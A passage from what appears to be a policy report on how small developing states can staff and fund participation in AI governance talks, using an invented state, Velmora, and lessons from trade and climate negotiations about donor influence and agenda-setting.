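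Hotel prices at the 2025 climate conference in Belém, Brazil, showed how quickly such a budget can fall short. Reuters' *UN holds emergency talks over sky-high costs for COP30 climate summit* (2025) reported quotes of around $700 per person per night, when the UN's daily allowance for sponsored delegates was $149. Brazil offered developing countries cheaper rooms at up to $220. The COP30 Presidency's *Meeting with the Bureau* records that the UN then raised the allowance to $197, which was still less than the top price of these rooms, even before meals. A fund with a fixed budget can pay the higher rate for only about three-quarters as many nights, and Climate Home News (2025) reported that the fund lacked the money to pay it to the usual number of people. Rich countries were affected too, and the Netherlands considered halving its delegation of ninety. That would still have left it with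 45 people, whereas a country with two sponsored delegates would have only one left after the same cut.

Support for AI meetings is newer and less predictable. For the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, selected participants from developing countries received support after a worldwide call for applications. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue lists the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry as contributors. One of the German foundations directed its money to civil society. CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance* describes grants that covered travel and up to three nights in Geneva for experts in fields such as digital rights. These experts can be useful allies, but they don't speak for their governments. The UN is still accepting contributions for the 2027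 session, so a finance ministry drawing up next year's budget can't assume that travel will be funded.

The neighbouring field of cybersecurity has a better model, which pays for the people who will negotiate. *Invitation for Transmissal of Nominations* (2026), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), offers sponsored government delegates a return flight to New York, accommodation and a daily allowance. That scheme also relies on voluntary donations and selects among applicants, so it guarantees nobody a place.

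A delegate with a ticket may still not get a visa in time. If the host country has no consulate nearby, applying can mean a separate trip abroad. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups that attended the 2026 Dialogue asked for help with visas for participants from the global South, and for organisers to confirm speakers at least two weeks ahead. Two weeks would still be too late for many visa applications. Formal UN meetings have interpreters for six languages, but small drafting groups usually work in English, so the official who knows the subject best may not speak English well enough to negotiate the wording.

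Officials who attend meetings online don't need a flight or a visa. About half of the roughly 250 people at a typical plenary of SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI standards, attend online, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). Klöck and colleagues recommend moving some technical climate meetings online too, provided that poorer countries get rooms with a good connection. Time zones are harder to fix. In July, a Geneva meeting that runs from nine in the morning to six in the evening lasts from seven in the evening until four in the morning in Fiji. An official can manage that for two nights, but probably not for two weeks, or if the office expects them at eight the next day. Officials who attend online also miss the conversations over coffee in which delegates say what they would really accept.

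### Coverage

Dividing the number of delegates by the number of sessions that run at the same time helps a team judge a meeting before booking anything. If this ratio, called coverage, is 1, the team can put one person in every session. Below 1, it has to miss some sessions, and above 1, it has people free to talk to other delegations, write reports or rest.

A climate conference runs at least 17 meetings in parallel, so a team of four has a coverage of 0.24, and even a team at the 15-delegate threshold has only 0.88. The UN's AI Dialogue was far easier to cover. Its organisers allowed at most two thematic discussions at once, partly to help smaller delegations. The United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* set out 14 hours of official sessions over two days, with two discussions in parallel for only four of those hours. One person could have attended more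 than three-quarters of the official programme, and two people could have covered all of it. There were also 59 side events, too many for a small team to follow.

The Dialogue, however, overlapped with two other events at the same conference centre. Digital Watch's *ITU to host AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva* lists the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, the World Summit on the Information Society Forum from 6 to 10 July, and the AI for Good summit, organised by the UN's telecoms agency, from 7 to 10 July. On the morning of 7 July, when the other two events were also running, the draft programme scheduled the discussion on safe AI at the same time as the one on human rights and accountability. Holding events together saves on flights, but a small delegation can cover fewer of the sessions. A lone delegate who cared about both incident warnings and redress had to choose between the two discussions.

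Standards meetings are also large. A timetable from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 for October 2024 shows about a full day of plenary at each end of the week, with nine working groups and some temporary groups meeting in parallel over the three days between. The committee has since added two more joint groups.

| Meeting | Meetings at once | Coverage with one delegate | Coverage with four |
|---|---|---|---|
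| Climate conference (2014 count) | At least 17 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| AI standards week (October 2024) | Up to 9, plus temporary groups | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| All three Geneva events (morning of 7 July 2026) | At least 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| UN AI Dialogue alone (July 2026) | At most 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

The ratio weights every meeting equally, which overstates the problem for a government that knows what it wants. If only three of the 17 climate meetings affect its position, a team of four has a coverage of 1.33 at those three. A country without priorities has to spread the same team across all 17. Coverage also doesn't measure the quality of participation, since a silent delegate counts as much as one who rewrites a paragraph.

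### The 2027 calendar

Velmora, the invented state with the one-page position, has one AI official. Suppose its cabinet adds an engineer from the computer emergency team, a lawyer from the justice ministry and a diplomat who already works at its UN mission in New York. The four of them will have a lot of work in the coming year.

ISO's *Meeting calendar* lists provisional meetings of the AI standards committee in Brazil in April and Portugal in October. The committee's October 2026 meeting in Montréal lasted five days, so each will probably take a week. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists the second UN Dialogue for 3 and 4 May in New York, back to back with a UN forum on science and technology. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives 21 and 22 June as the dates of the next AI summit, in Geneva. AI for Good begins in Geneva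 the same day as the summit and lasts until 25 June, according to the Social Science Research Council's *2027 AI for Good Global Summit* listing.

The table compares sending all four of Velmora's officials to everything with sending just enough people to fill one seat in each parallel meeting.

| Meeting in 2027 | Days | Person-days if all four go | Person-days for one seat in every meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
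| Standards week, Brazil, April | 5 | 20 | 29 |
| UN Dialogue, New York, May | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| AI summit and AI for Good, Geneva, June | 5 | 20 | 7 |
| Standards week, Portugal, October | 5 | 20 | 29 |
| Total | 17 | 68 | 69 |

The last column rests on the rough assumptions that each standards week has nine groups meeting for three days and a plenary on the other two, that the Dialogue has two parallel meetings throughout, and that each Geneva event is a single meeting. The resulting count is too high for the Dialogue and certainly too low for the Geneva events.

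If all four people attend every meeting and each trip takes a day in each direction, travel adds 32 person-days, or slightly fewer because the diplomat already lives in New York. Allowing a day of preparation and reporting for each day in session brings the total to 168. The four work about 880 days a year between them, so the meetings would take up nearly a fifth of the time they also need for drafting laws and answering questions from parliament.

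People who work on AI governance often complain that there are too many forums, and the figures support that complaint for the diplomatic meetings. The New York and Geneva events together need only 11 person-days in the last column, while a two-week climate conference would need about 200 if 17 meetings really ran in parallel on all twelve working days. No single AI meeting for diplomats is hard to staff, but each has its own registration, travel, host and preparation. The 2026 Dialogue took eight months to prepare, with consultations and an April deadline for written submissions. Switzerland is also planning a series of events before its summit.

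The standards committee, by contrast, accounts for 58 of the 69 person-days, because its meetings are large and technical, and no four-person team could cover them. So the claim about too many forums holds for AI diplomacy but not for AI standards. A government that spends its whole travel budget on summits may be avoiding the forum where staff shortages hurt it most. The calendar leaves out clubs that haven't invited Velmora and agreements that appear with little warning, as the Paris Call did in November 2026.

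### Dividing four people

A team can divide the work by forum, so that each official learns one forum's procedures and gets to know its regular participants. It can also divide by subject, which lets one official follow a topic such as incident reporting from the UN to the standards committee and notice when the two texts conflict. For a climate conference, where one meeting occupies the whole team, dividing by subject is the only sensible choice. It usually works for AI too, since most of the diplomatic meetings are small enough for one or two people. The exception is standards work, where an engineer should stay with one working group because the other experts there have been arguing about the same draft for years.

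Velmora's position page determines most of its schedule. The first request on the page is for warning of serious incidents, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists AI incident reporting among the committee's new areas of work. The engineer follows that project online in April, if Velmora's national standards body has joined the committee, and goes to Portugal in October. The AI official flies to New York in May to join the diplomat. In June the AI official and the lawyer spend three days in Geneva, if Switzerland invites them to the summit. This takes 20 person-days in session and eight of travel, compared with 100 for sending everybody to every meeting. At least one of the four is always at home to get an answer from a minister while a colleague is negotiating, support that many trade missions could not rely on.

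The New York trip is the hardest to justify because Velmora can't win a binding promise at the Dialogue. Velmora goes because the diplomat costs nothing to send and the AI official needs to meet people from other small states, who might later share the work of covering meetings. If flying to New York meant the official would miss the Portugal meeting, the diplomat should attend the Dialogue alone.

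The rule behind these choices is to send someone in person only if delegates at the meeting can still change, or decide whether to write, a text that affects one of the country's ranked requests, and if the same person can attend the next round. The second condition will sometimes keep a government away from an important meeting, and a minister may reasonably overrule it for a one-off event such as a signing. For ordinary negotiations, the condition is worth keeping even if the government misses some important meetings, because a newcomer will spend most of the first meeting finding out what happened at the last one. The team can follow everything else through documents or a friendly neighbour's notes.

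A team that ignores the rule usually shows it in recognizable ways. Its delegates read out a statement and leave for another meeting before anyone replies. The country sends a different person each time, or attends the summit and misses the technical session three months later. Its delegates fly home before the final night, when the hardest bargaining often takes place (the 2019 climate conference overran by more than 40 hours). Reports from one meeting reach home after the next has begun. A busy team will show one or two of these signs in any year. A team that shows most of them should drop a forum altogether, starting with the one where nobody can name a sentence the country wanted to change.

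## Using outside help without adopting the helper's position

A team of four can't read every draft or work out what every rule would cost, so it will need outside help. But the governments and companies with the money and expertise to help usually care about the outcome of the negotiation. A ministry that accepts a free study, an adviser or a computing cluster from them can gradually adopt their position even if no one threatens or deceives it.

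### Six kinds of help

| Form of help | What the ministry gains | How its position can shift |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Officials who understand the subject | The course teaches the trainer's preferred solution and skips the others |
| Commissioned studies | Estimates of what a rule would cost | The funder picks the question |
| Embedded advisers | A specialist with a desk in the ministry | The adviser's salary and next job depend on the funder |
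| Legal aid | Lawyers for drafting and disputes | The funder may decline to pay for a case against its friends |
| Drafting by non-governmental organisations (NGOs) | Finished text, sometimes overnight | The organisation's own aims enter the text |
| Equipment | Computers, cloud credit or access to models | Officials avoid rules that might annoy the supplier |

The funder's choice of which studies to pay for is the easiest influence to miss. Suppose a cloud company finances a study of how AI could raise incomes in Velmora, the invented state with one AI official. Every figure in the study may be sound, but nobody has paid for a study of what a day without mobile payments would cost. The cabinet therefore has an estimate of the benefits of quick adoption but none of the benefits of early warning.

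A first draft has influence because its wording stays in unless someone argues for a change. An adviser writing Velmora's reply on incident reporting might limit the duty to "major" incidents and borrow her home country's legal definition, such as a threshold of five million affected users. A failure that affected everyone in Velmora would then not count. An official with two hours to clear the text could easily overlook that.

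Officials whose salaries or servers depend on one foreign government will hesitate to oppose it in public for fear of losing that support, even if the donor never mentions withdrawing it. A supplier can also cut off access to a model. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants the buyer to have that power too. Asked at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown in November 2026 whether her government should be able to cut off a frontier company's models in an emergency, she replied, "It has to be a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

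### What trade negotiators said about donors

In the 2000s the EU negotiated trade deals, called Economic Partnership Agreements, with countries in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. *Manoeuvring at the Margins* reports that nine of the 18 small-state representatives in Brussels interviewed for the study said their main source of information on these talks was the EU, the other party to the negotiations.

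This was less reckless than it sounds, because the EU had data that nobody else had, and a delegate can check a tariff rate. Forecasts of a deal's effect on local firms are harder to check because they depend on assumptions, and most of these countries had trade statistics but few impact assessments of their own. More studies would not necessarily have helped. One negotiator told the researchers, "I do not think there is a shortage of studies", and added that someone had to filter the information.

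The survey's respondents also said which lobby groups had the most influence on trade policy. They put international donors second, behind domestic business and well ahead of trade unions and universities, and a quarter put donors first. These answers are opinions, and they don't show whether the influence was good or bad, or which clauses, if any, donors changed. But most of the respondents were officials whom the donors were helping.

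Some negotiators were also afraid of the large states. One said, "they can hold us by the necks because they have development finance". The researchers recorded many such fears. A delegate who expects punishment will drop a demand before anyone threatens them, so it matters less whether a donor would really have stopped the money.

When the researchers asked what changes at home would help most, respondents ranked more donor assistance last of six options. Government officials rated it slightly higher than business people and campaigners did, perhaps because officials received most of it. One of the other options was political leadership, which no donor can supply. Donors could fairly object to that comparison, but it also gives them a reason to expect less from another training course.

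### Ghana

The researchers' case study of Ghana, based on interviews in August 2008, covers nearly every form of help in the table. The World Trade Organization (WTO) and other bodies trained officials. The American aid agency paid for most of an overhaul of the statistical databases. The European Commission financed studies of the likely effects of the trade deal it was negotiating with Ghana. Britain's aid department supported long-term advisers in Ghana's trade ministry.

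Britain was then an EU member, so it was on the opposite side from Ghana both in the talks on that deal and at the WTO. The researchers questioned whether a government in that position should pay for Ghana's advisers, and some interviewees said donor projects had distorted Ghana's policy-making. The case study shows a conflict of interest, though not that a British-funded adviser altered a particular Ghanaian demand. The conflict is reason enough to change the arrangement, because an adviser's good faith is very hard for outsiders to check.

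The help also had few lasting effects. In one project, several donors spent three years helping Ghana write a trade policy, with fairly wide consultation, and the cabinet approved it. Interviewees praised some of the projects for improving policy in the short term. But many of the activities stopped when the funding ended, because everyone had hoped that the national budget or another donor would take over. Ghana's own spending on trade policy had been falling for five years when the EU talks reached the stage where it needed more analysts.

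Ghana's government is therefore partly to blame. But the donors made the problem easier to neglect, because a trade ministry with foreign-paid analysts has a weak case when it asks the finance ministry for permanent posts. *Manoeuvring at the Margins* concludes that donor projects meant to fill staffing gaps can make it harder for small states to recruit and keep people. Ghana's experience alone can't prove this, and nobody knows how the country would have negotiated without help.

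The researchers recommended that donors send their money through independent third parties and let governments choose their own experts and hire them for long periods. They named the Commonwealth Secretariat as one suitable third party. The Secretariat had co-sponsored the study, and Britain is one of its main funders, so a cautious ministry would want to know who there picks the experts.

### Lawyers who answer to their client

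Trade law has a better model in the Advisory Centre on WTO Law, an intergovernmental organisation in Geneva that opened in 2001 and is independent of the WTO. Its lawyers give developing countries free legal opinions, train their officials and represent them in disputes at subsidised hourly rates, which are lowest for the least developed countries (LDCs). Rich member governments have paid for much of this but can't use the lawyers themselves. The country that asks for an opinion chooses the question, and the answer is confidential. If two client countries are on opposite sides of a dispute, the centre can arrange outside lawyers for one of them.

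In one of its first cases, the centre helped Peru challenge EU rules that stopped it from selling a Pacific fish as sardines, even though several EU governments helped fund the centre. Peru won in 2002. In 2004 the centre helped Bangladesh become the first least developed country to bring a WTO complaint, over Indian duties on batteries, and India lifted the duties before a panel ruled. Two successes are not a full record, but an adviser controlled by its funders would probably not have taken Peru's case.

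A copy of the centre would have less to do in AI, where there is little binding law and no court. Even in trade, winning a case has meant less since December 2019, when the WTO's appeals body no longer had enough judges to hear appeals and losing governments could block rulings by appealing. But lawyers with the same terms of employment could still read a draft declaration for a ministry and explain, for example, what a promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate" would require of a developer. They couldn't set the ministry's goals, though, and Ghana's difficulties began before a lawyer would have been useful.

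### Climate campaigners as advisers

Much of the outside help in the climate talks comes from NGOs. Nicholas Chan argues in *Beyond Delegation Size* (2021) that counting delegates leaves out this part of a developing country's negotiating capacity. NGOs provide legal and scientific advice and help with drafting, and some of their staff join national delegations. The Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development, a group of lawyers in London, has advised island states since around the time governments negotiated the 1992 climate convention.

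An NGO lawyer can read a new draft overnight while a two-person delegation sleeps. The lawyer may also have attended more negotiating rounds than any official in the delegation and can remember why a strange phrase is in the text. No government on the opposing side pays the lawyer, at least directly.

NGOs have their own aims and funders. An environmental group and an island government both want deep emissions cuts, so their interests can look identical until the government has to choose between a tougher target and more money for sea walls. Relying on the same adviser for years may also leave a ministry with no staff of its own who can do the work. Klöck and Castro describe the extreme case, delegations whose only member was an outside expert.

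The same thing could happen in AI talks. An AI safety group that lends Velmora a lawyer probably cares most about limits on training powerful models, a subject Velmora's cabinet has told its delegates not to discuss. The lawyer could still be very useful on incident warnings if the ministry shows her the page first and she agrees to keep to it.

### The UN fund that does not yet exist

The largest and least certain proposal for AI assistance is a fund that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for in New Delhi in February 2026. It would build "skills, data, affordable computing power, and inclusive ecosystems" in developing countries. He set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026).

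The idea for the fund came from the UN advisory body's 2024 report. Guterres set out a design in July 2025 in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*. The fund would start with countries that have almost no AI expertise, computing power or usable data. With $1 billion to $3 billion, it would try to move a group of them up one level in two to four years. By then they should have a national strategy, some basic computing power, a small pool of specialists and the ability to take part effectively in international talks.

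In late November 2026 the fund was still a proposal. The UN's account of the Bridgetown summit, republished by allAfrica, mentions no pledges. The summit's closing text urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Chatham House points out that his successor can't abolish the UN Global Dialogue, because the General Assembly created it. The fund doesn't exist yet, so his successor could drop the proposal.

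An older UN fund suggests how hard the money will be to raise. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) reports that nine governments and three philanthropic organisations committed a total of $8.6 million between the fund's start in 2023 and March 2026. Guterres's target is about 350 times that amount.

Even $3 billion would buy little equipment if it were divided equally among the 92 states that the UN classes as vulnerable (the LDCs, landlocked developing countries and small island developing states), because each would get about $33 million. A South Centre policy brief from May 2026 cites data centre construction costs of at least $5 million per megawatt in the Asia-Pacific region, and 10 to 20% above the world average in Africa. That $5 million would employ three officials for about twenty years, assuming each costs $80,000 a year. The brief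 calls for outside money for data centres, which is reasonable if the goal is an AI industry, but a government that mainly wants a say in safety rules would do better to spend the money on officials.

Testing AI systems in a country's own languages is a smaller investment that could serve both goals. The UN's scientific panel on AI pointed to the value of such testing in a brief released the day before the Bridgetown summit. A university team that can show where a model becomes unsafe in Velmoran gives the country's delegate evidence that no donor or developer has filtered.

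### What states offer

American assistance is closely tied to exports. In July 2025, President Trump's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* required the Commerce Department to set up a programme for selling complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. Groups of companies assemble the packages and name their target countries, and the US government can support them with loans, guarantees, feasibility studies and technical assistance. The order's stated aim is for the world to adopt American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models" and to depend less on the technology of America's adversaries.

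A buyer might share that second aim, and American systems are among the best available. But the United States also opposes anything that resembles global governance of AI, so a ministry that depends on its support may hesitate to back a binding UN agreement.

China announced its own capacity-building plan in September 2024 and promised ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. It presents this help as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries while respecting their sovereignty. Its 2023 proposal on AI governance opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold other countries back. Many developing countries agree, but the wording also suits China in its dispute with the United States over advanced chips. China has since built up a separate organisation for AI cooperation, and attending a workshop can be a first step towards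 joining it.

Chatham House describes many countries as choosing between proprietary American systems and Chinese models that anyone can download. They could also work with other partners. Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Jahangir and Hendrix report that South Korea's president proposed a Global AI Hub at the UN in September 2026 so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits. Fourteen countries, including Kenya, Senegal, Trinidad and Tobago, India and China, have nominated institutions for a capacity-building network, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. A network with many members makes it harder for any one of them to decide what is taught, though the biggest will probably supply most of the teachers.

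### What companies and institutes offer

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offered to help governments build data centres and to supply versions of ChatGPT adapted to local needs. In return, it expected partner countries to invest in Stargate, its data-centre project. The company described the offer as a way for countries to build on "democratic" AI instead of an authoritarian alternative. Velmora might like the product, but such a supplier shouldn't help draft the rule requiring companies to warn Velmora within 72 hours of a serious incident, because the rule would apply to the supplier too.

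Other companies want AI to spread faster. allAfrica reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, conceded at the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some respects advancing faster than safety work, but still argued for quicker adoption, especially in the global South. Microsoft sells cloud services and would benefit from quicker adoption, though Smith may still be right. At the India summit in February, leading developers voluntarily committed to strengthen tests of their models across languages and cultures. The South Centre brief notes that they are to report their own progress. The tests may be useful, but a ministry that relies on them will know only about the failures that a company looked for and chose to publish.

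Policy institutes often help earlier, when a government is writing its first strategy. They have many opportunities to do so, since 84% of the LDCs had no national AI strategy in 2024, according to the July 2025 United Nations report. Rwanda wrote its AI policy with help from The Future Society, an AI governance institute, and Germany's development agency. The institute describes the work as a joint effort that drew on workshops with Rwandan officials, businesses and researchers. Good consultation reduces the risk of adopting the helper's position, but consultants still tend to choose the topics people comment on.

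The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, which the former British prime minister founded, places advisers inside governments. One of its major donors is Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which sells databases and cloud services to governments. The institute says it is separate from Oracle and independent of its donors. A ministry asking the institute where to store health records should know about this connection, whether or not the connection has affected the institute's advice.

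There is much less evidence that these offers have changed a government's position than there is in trade. Iluobe and Selvan argue that technology companies influence which AI issues African governments treat as priorities, but nobody seems to have asked AI negotiators the questions that the Oxford and Commonwealth researchers asked about trade. The public record mostly covers who pays and what they say they want. That is enough for a ministry to decide how much care an offer needs.

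### Five tests before accepting

The trade researchers' advice and Ghana's experience suggest five questions to ask about an offer.

- **Does the money come through an independent channel?** Someone with no stake in the negotiation should stand between the funder and the adviser. A UN agency or regional bank may qualify, but only if the funder can't earmark the money for a particular answer.
- **Can the ministry choose the expert?** It should write the job description, pick from more than one candidate and be able to dismiss the person without asking the donor.
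- **Is everything disclosed?** The ministry should publish who pays, how much and for what. Advisers should list their other clients. Their advice can stay confidential, as at the Advisory Centre.
- **Does the funding last for several years?** Three years is a sensible minimum for a negotiating post, with a date on which the national budget takes over the salary. An annual grant gives the donor a chance to show displeasure every twelve months.
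- **Does a national official hold the pen?** Outsiders can comment on a position or suggest wording, but an official should write the first version and be able to explain every line without the adviser present.

The last test matters most for advice on a position and hardly applies to a course on how language models work. For equipment, the contract matters more than the channel. The answers below cover the proposed UN fund, as Guterres's 2025 report describes it, and the American export programme under the 2025 order.

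| Test | Proposed UN fund | American export programme |
|---|---|---|
| Independent channel | Mostly. Independent experts would assess proposals, but donors would sit on the steering committee | No. The sellers and their government deal with the buyer |
| Choice of experts | Unsettled. National bodies would design programmes if the fund copied the model of the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria | Limited. Companies assemble the package |
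| Disclosure | Mostly. Contributions and decisions would be public, but financial reports would give only total spending | Partial. The order is public, but a contract may not be |
| Multi-year funding | Partial. The plan covers two to four years and then an exit | Possible, though the buyer has to repay a loan |
| National pen | Probably, unless the fund's milestones dictate the contents of a strategy | Depends on the contract. Spreading American governance models is a stated aim |

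The fund does better on most of the tests, but it has no money to give. Its design also has two weaknesses that governments could still fix. First, donors could tie payments to milestones, and a milestone could require a national AI strategy "consistent with" a named framework instead of leaving the country free to write its own. Second, the report suggests that creditor governments might cancel debts in exchange for spending on AI, which would put a country's largest creditor in a strong position to comment on its plans. Financial reports on each grant, instead of one total, would make both kinds of pressure easier to see.

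The export programme is not an independent channel, and that alone should rule it out as a source of policy advice. It may still be a good deal as a source of computers. A ministry can buy the hardware and decline the feasibility study, or commission its own study from a university. It should also have different officials negotiate the purchase and the safety rules, which is difficult with a team of four but possible if the finance ministry does the buying.

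A government that turns down every adviser paid from abroad may go into the talks knowing less than anyone else there. *Manoeuvring at the Margins* found that small states valued outside consultants and training even while complaining of bias. A ministry that can't find a neutral expert can ask two biased ones with opposing interests, such as one from a developer and one from a safety group, to comment on the same page, and can probably rely on the advice where they agree.

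Velmora would face this problem if it won its fallback position on language safety, which is free access for its university to test developers' models. The companies being tested would then be providing the technical assistance. If a developer could withdraw access after a bad result, the university would have a reason to test the model less strictly, so the agreement should fix the period of access in advance.

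## Getting an issue onto the agenda

Velmora wants warning within 72 hours when a serious AI incident affects its systems. Its delegate may have clear instructions and a good adviser but never get to raise the request, because the meeting is about something else. Organisers decide most of a meeting's agenda before it opens. A small team can influence those decisions by email and telephone, which cost less than flights, but it has to know when organisers make them.

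### How an agenda takes shape

There are usually five steps, though an informal summit may skip one or two.

| Step | What happens | Who usually controls it | What a small state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A resolution creates the talks and fixes their subject | The states that sponsor the resolution, or the host of a summit | Ask a sponsor to add a phrase that covers its issue |
| List of topics | The organisers choose the sessions and their titles | The chair or host, with the secretariat | Answer the call for written suggestions |
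| First draft | Someone writes the text that everyone else will edit | The chair, the secretariat or a large delegation with a text ready | Send the drafter one finished sentence |
| Small closed meeting | A few delegations settle the disputed points | The chair, who picks the guests | Work through its group's coordinator |
| Chair's summary | The chair describes what delegations said | The chair | Put its request in writing, where anyone can check it |

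The setting of a forum's mandate is the easiest step to miss, because diplomats in New York often settle it a year before any AI specialist gets involved. For example, the mandate of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance excludes military uses. It also allows delegates to discuss AI but not to negotiate, so they couldn't have secured a binding duty to report incidents there.

When the organisers choose topics, adding a few words to a session title can work better than proposing a new item, because other governments notice a new item and may oppose it. If Velmora gets "and incident reporting" added to the title of a session on safety, its delegate can speak on the subject without being ruled out of order.

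The first draft matters even more when decisions are made by consensus, because a delegate who wants to add a sentence later needs everybody to accept it. The drafter is usually short of time and may welcome clean wording from a lawyer in a small ministry.

Delegations do not vote on a chair's summary, so it is not binding. But the chair chooses whether to write that "many delegations" or "some delegations" supported an idea, and governments quote those phrases for years as evidence of international opinion.

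### The Green Room

The best-known small closed meetings take place at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Delegates call them Green Room meetings, after the director-general's conference room in Geneva. The director-general, or the minister chairing a conference, invites some 20 to 40 delegations, nearly always including the biggest traders, to work out the hardest points. The full membership sees the result afterwards.

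Anger about closed Green Room meetings came to a head in Seattle in 1999, where the WTO's 135 members were trying to launch a new round of talks. The American chair, Charlene Barshefsky, told delegates that she reserved the right to use a more exclusive process if the open working groups failed. Many ministers from Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America then waited outside while others bargained. The African ministers said they could not join a consensus under those conditions, and the conference ended without a declaration. It might have failed anyway, because the United States and the EU were far apart on farming. Still, the excluded ministers had reminded the other members that a Green Room deal needs the consent of those outside the room.

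Critics object to the size of the meetings, and also to the lack of public minutes and of any written rule on who is invited. Ministers who were not invited may first see the text on the last night, when they must either accept it or take the blame if the talks collapse.

The WTO's secretariat defends the practice as practical. If each of the more than 160 members spoke for three minutes on one disputed paragraph, a single round would take eight hours. Ministers also won't reveal what they would settle for in front of the whole membership. Every member keeps the right to refuse the result.

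This is a good reason to hold small meetings, but not to keep the guest list informal or circulate the text so late. After Seattle, the WTO tried harder to invite the coordinators of the African group, the least developed countries and other groups, and to report back to everyone else. That helped, but the bargaining could still move to a smaller group. In July 2008 about thirty ministers attended the Green Room in Geneva, but the hardest bargaining took place among seven members: Australia, Brazil, China, the EU, India, Japan and the United States. None of the seven was African, and the talks broke down before they reached cotton, the subject that mattered most to several African governments.

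A state like Velmora would gain more from a coordinator who agrees to present its proposed sentence in the negotiations, and from a rule giving everyone a night to read the text, than from a seat in the room. A seat would do little because its delegate would be one of forty.

### Cotton

On 30 April 2003 Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali asked the WTO to deal with cotton separately from the rest of farm trade. Cotton was one of their few important exports, and subsidies to growers in richer countries, above all the United States, were pushing down the world price. The four wanted an end to the subsidies within three years, with compensation for the least developed producers in the meantime. The IDEAS Centre, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, helped them prepare the case. In June Burkina Faso's president, Blaise Compaoré, presented it to a trade committee in Geneva himself, which is rare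 for a head of state.

The four countries got cotton its own place on the agenda at the ministerial conference in Cancún that September, partly because their request was narrow and the harm was easy to explain. The draft text was disappointing because it gave no date for ending the subsidies and suggested that international lenders help the countries diversify their economies. The conference then collapsed, mainly over other subjects.

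In 2004 WTO members moved cotton back into the general talks on agriculture, promised to treat it "ambitiously, expeditiously and specifically", and set up a subcommittee to follow it. At Hong Kong in 2005 the rich members promised to end export subsidies on cotton and to let in cotton from the least developed countries duty-free. A decision in Nairobi in 2015 reinforced both promises.

These gains were real but left most of the problem in place. The most damaging subsidies were domestic payments to farmers for growing cotton, and deeper cuts to those depended on a round of talks that never concluded. The four countries had obtained an agenda item and a subcommittee, but they didn't get their compensation. Brazil had meanwhile challenged the American subsidies through the WTO's dispute system and won, and in 2014 the United States paid it $300 million to settle the case. Unlike the four,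 Brazil had the lawyers for a long dispute and enough trade with the United States to threaten retaliation.

### Loss and damage

Climate negotiators use "loss and damage" for harm that people can't prevent or adapt to, such as the loss of land to the sea. In 1991, while governments were drafting the UN climate convention, Vanuatu proposed an international insurance pool on behalf of AOSIS, the coalition of small island states. The pool would have compensated low-lying countries for the effects of rising seas, and rich countries would have had to pay into it according to their income and emissions. The convention adopted in 1992 mentions insurance but doesn't set up the pool.

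The idea came back in stages. Governments included the phrase "loss and damage" in the negotiating plan they agreed in Bali in 2007. In Warsaw in 2013 they set up a body to study the subject, and in the Paris Agreement of 2015 they gave it its own article. In exchange, the islands had to accept a sentence in the accompanying decision ruling out the article as a basis for liability or compensation. Developing countries asked for a finance facility at Glasgow in 2021, but governments agreed to a series of discussions instead.

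In 2022 Pakistan, then chairing the Group of 77 and China (G77), the main bloc of developing countries, led the request for a formal agenda item on funding. After long arguments, the item was on the agenda when the climate conference in Egypt opened on 6 November, on the understanding that it would not cover liability. On 20 November the conference agreed to create a fund.

The islands waited 31 years for a result on their proposal, then got one within two weeks once it was a formal agenda item. Their decades of building the case also contributed, as did the catastrophic floods in Pakistan that summer, which made the case harder to refuse. But until 2022, no session of the conference had been obliged to give them an answer about money.

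The fund is much weaker than the pool Vanuatu proposed. Contributions are voluntary, and the first pledges, made in Dubai in 2023, came to roughly $700 million for the whole world. According to Verum Signal's fact-check *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), the fund set aside $20 million after floods in Nepal in August 2026, its first response to a single disaster. That was less than 1% of the estimated cost of recovery, though Nepal secured a separate $20 million from the fund in September.

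Both issues moved forward after losing the part that rich countries feared most. For cotton this was a deadline for ending farm payments, and for loss and damage it was liability. Velmora's request for redress, which would let victims sue a foreign developer, may well be treated the same way and reach the agenda as "support for affected countries", with no mention of courts. The cabinet should decide in advance whether it would accept that. The islands accepted a similar compromise and got a fund, but they gave up a legal claim that they might have valued more.

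### From "safety" to "impact"

The AI summits have no mandate from any organisation. Each host chooses the theme and the guests, so the agenda can change a great deal from one meeting to the next.

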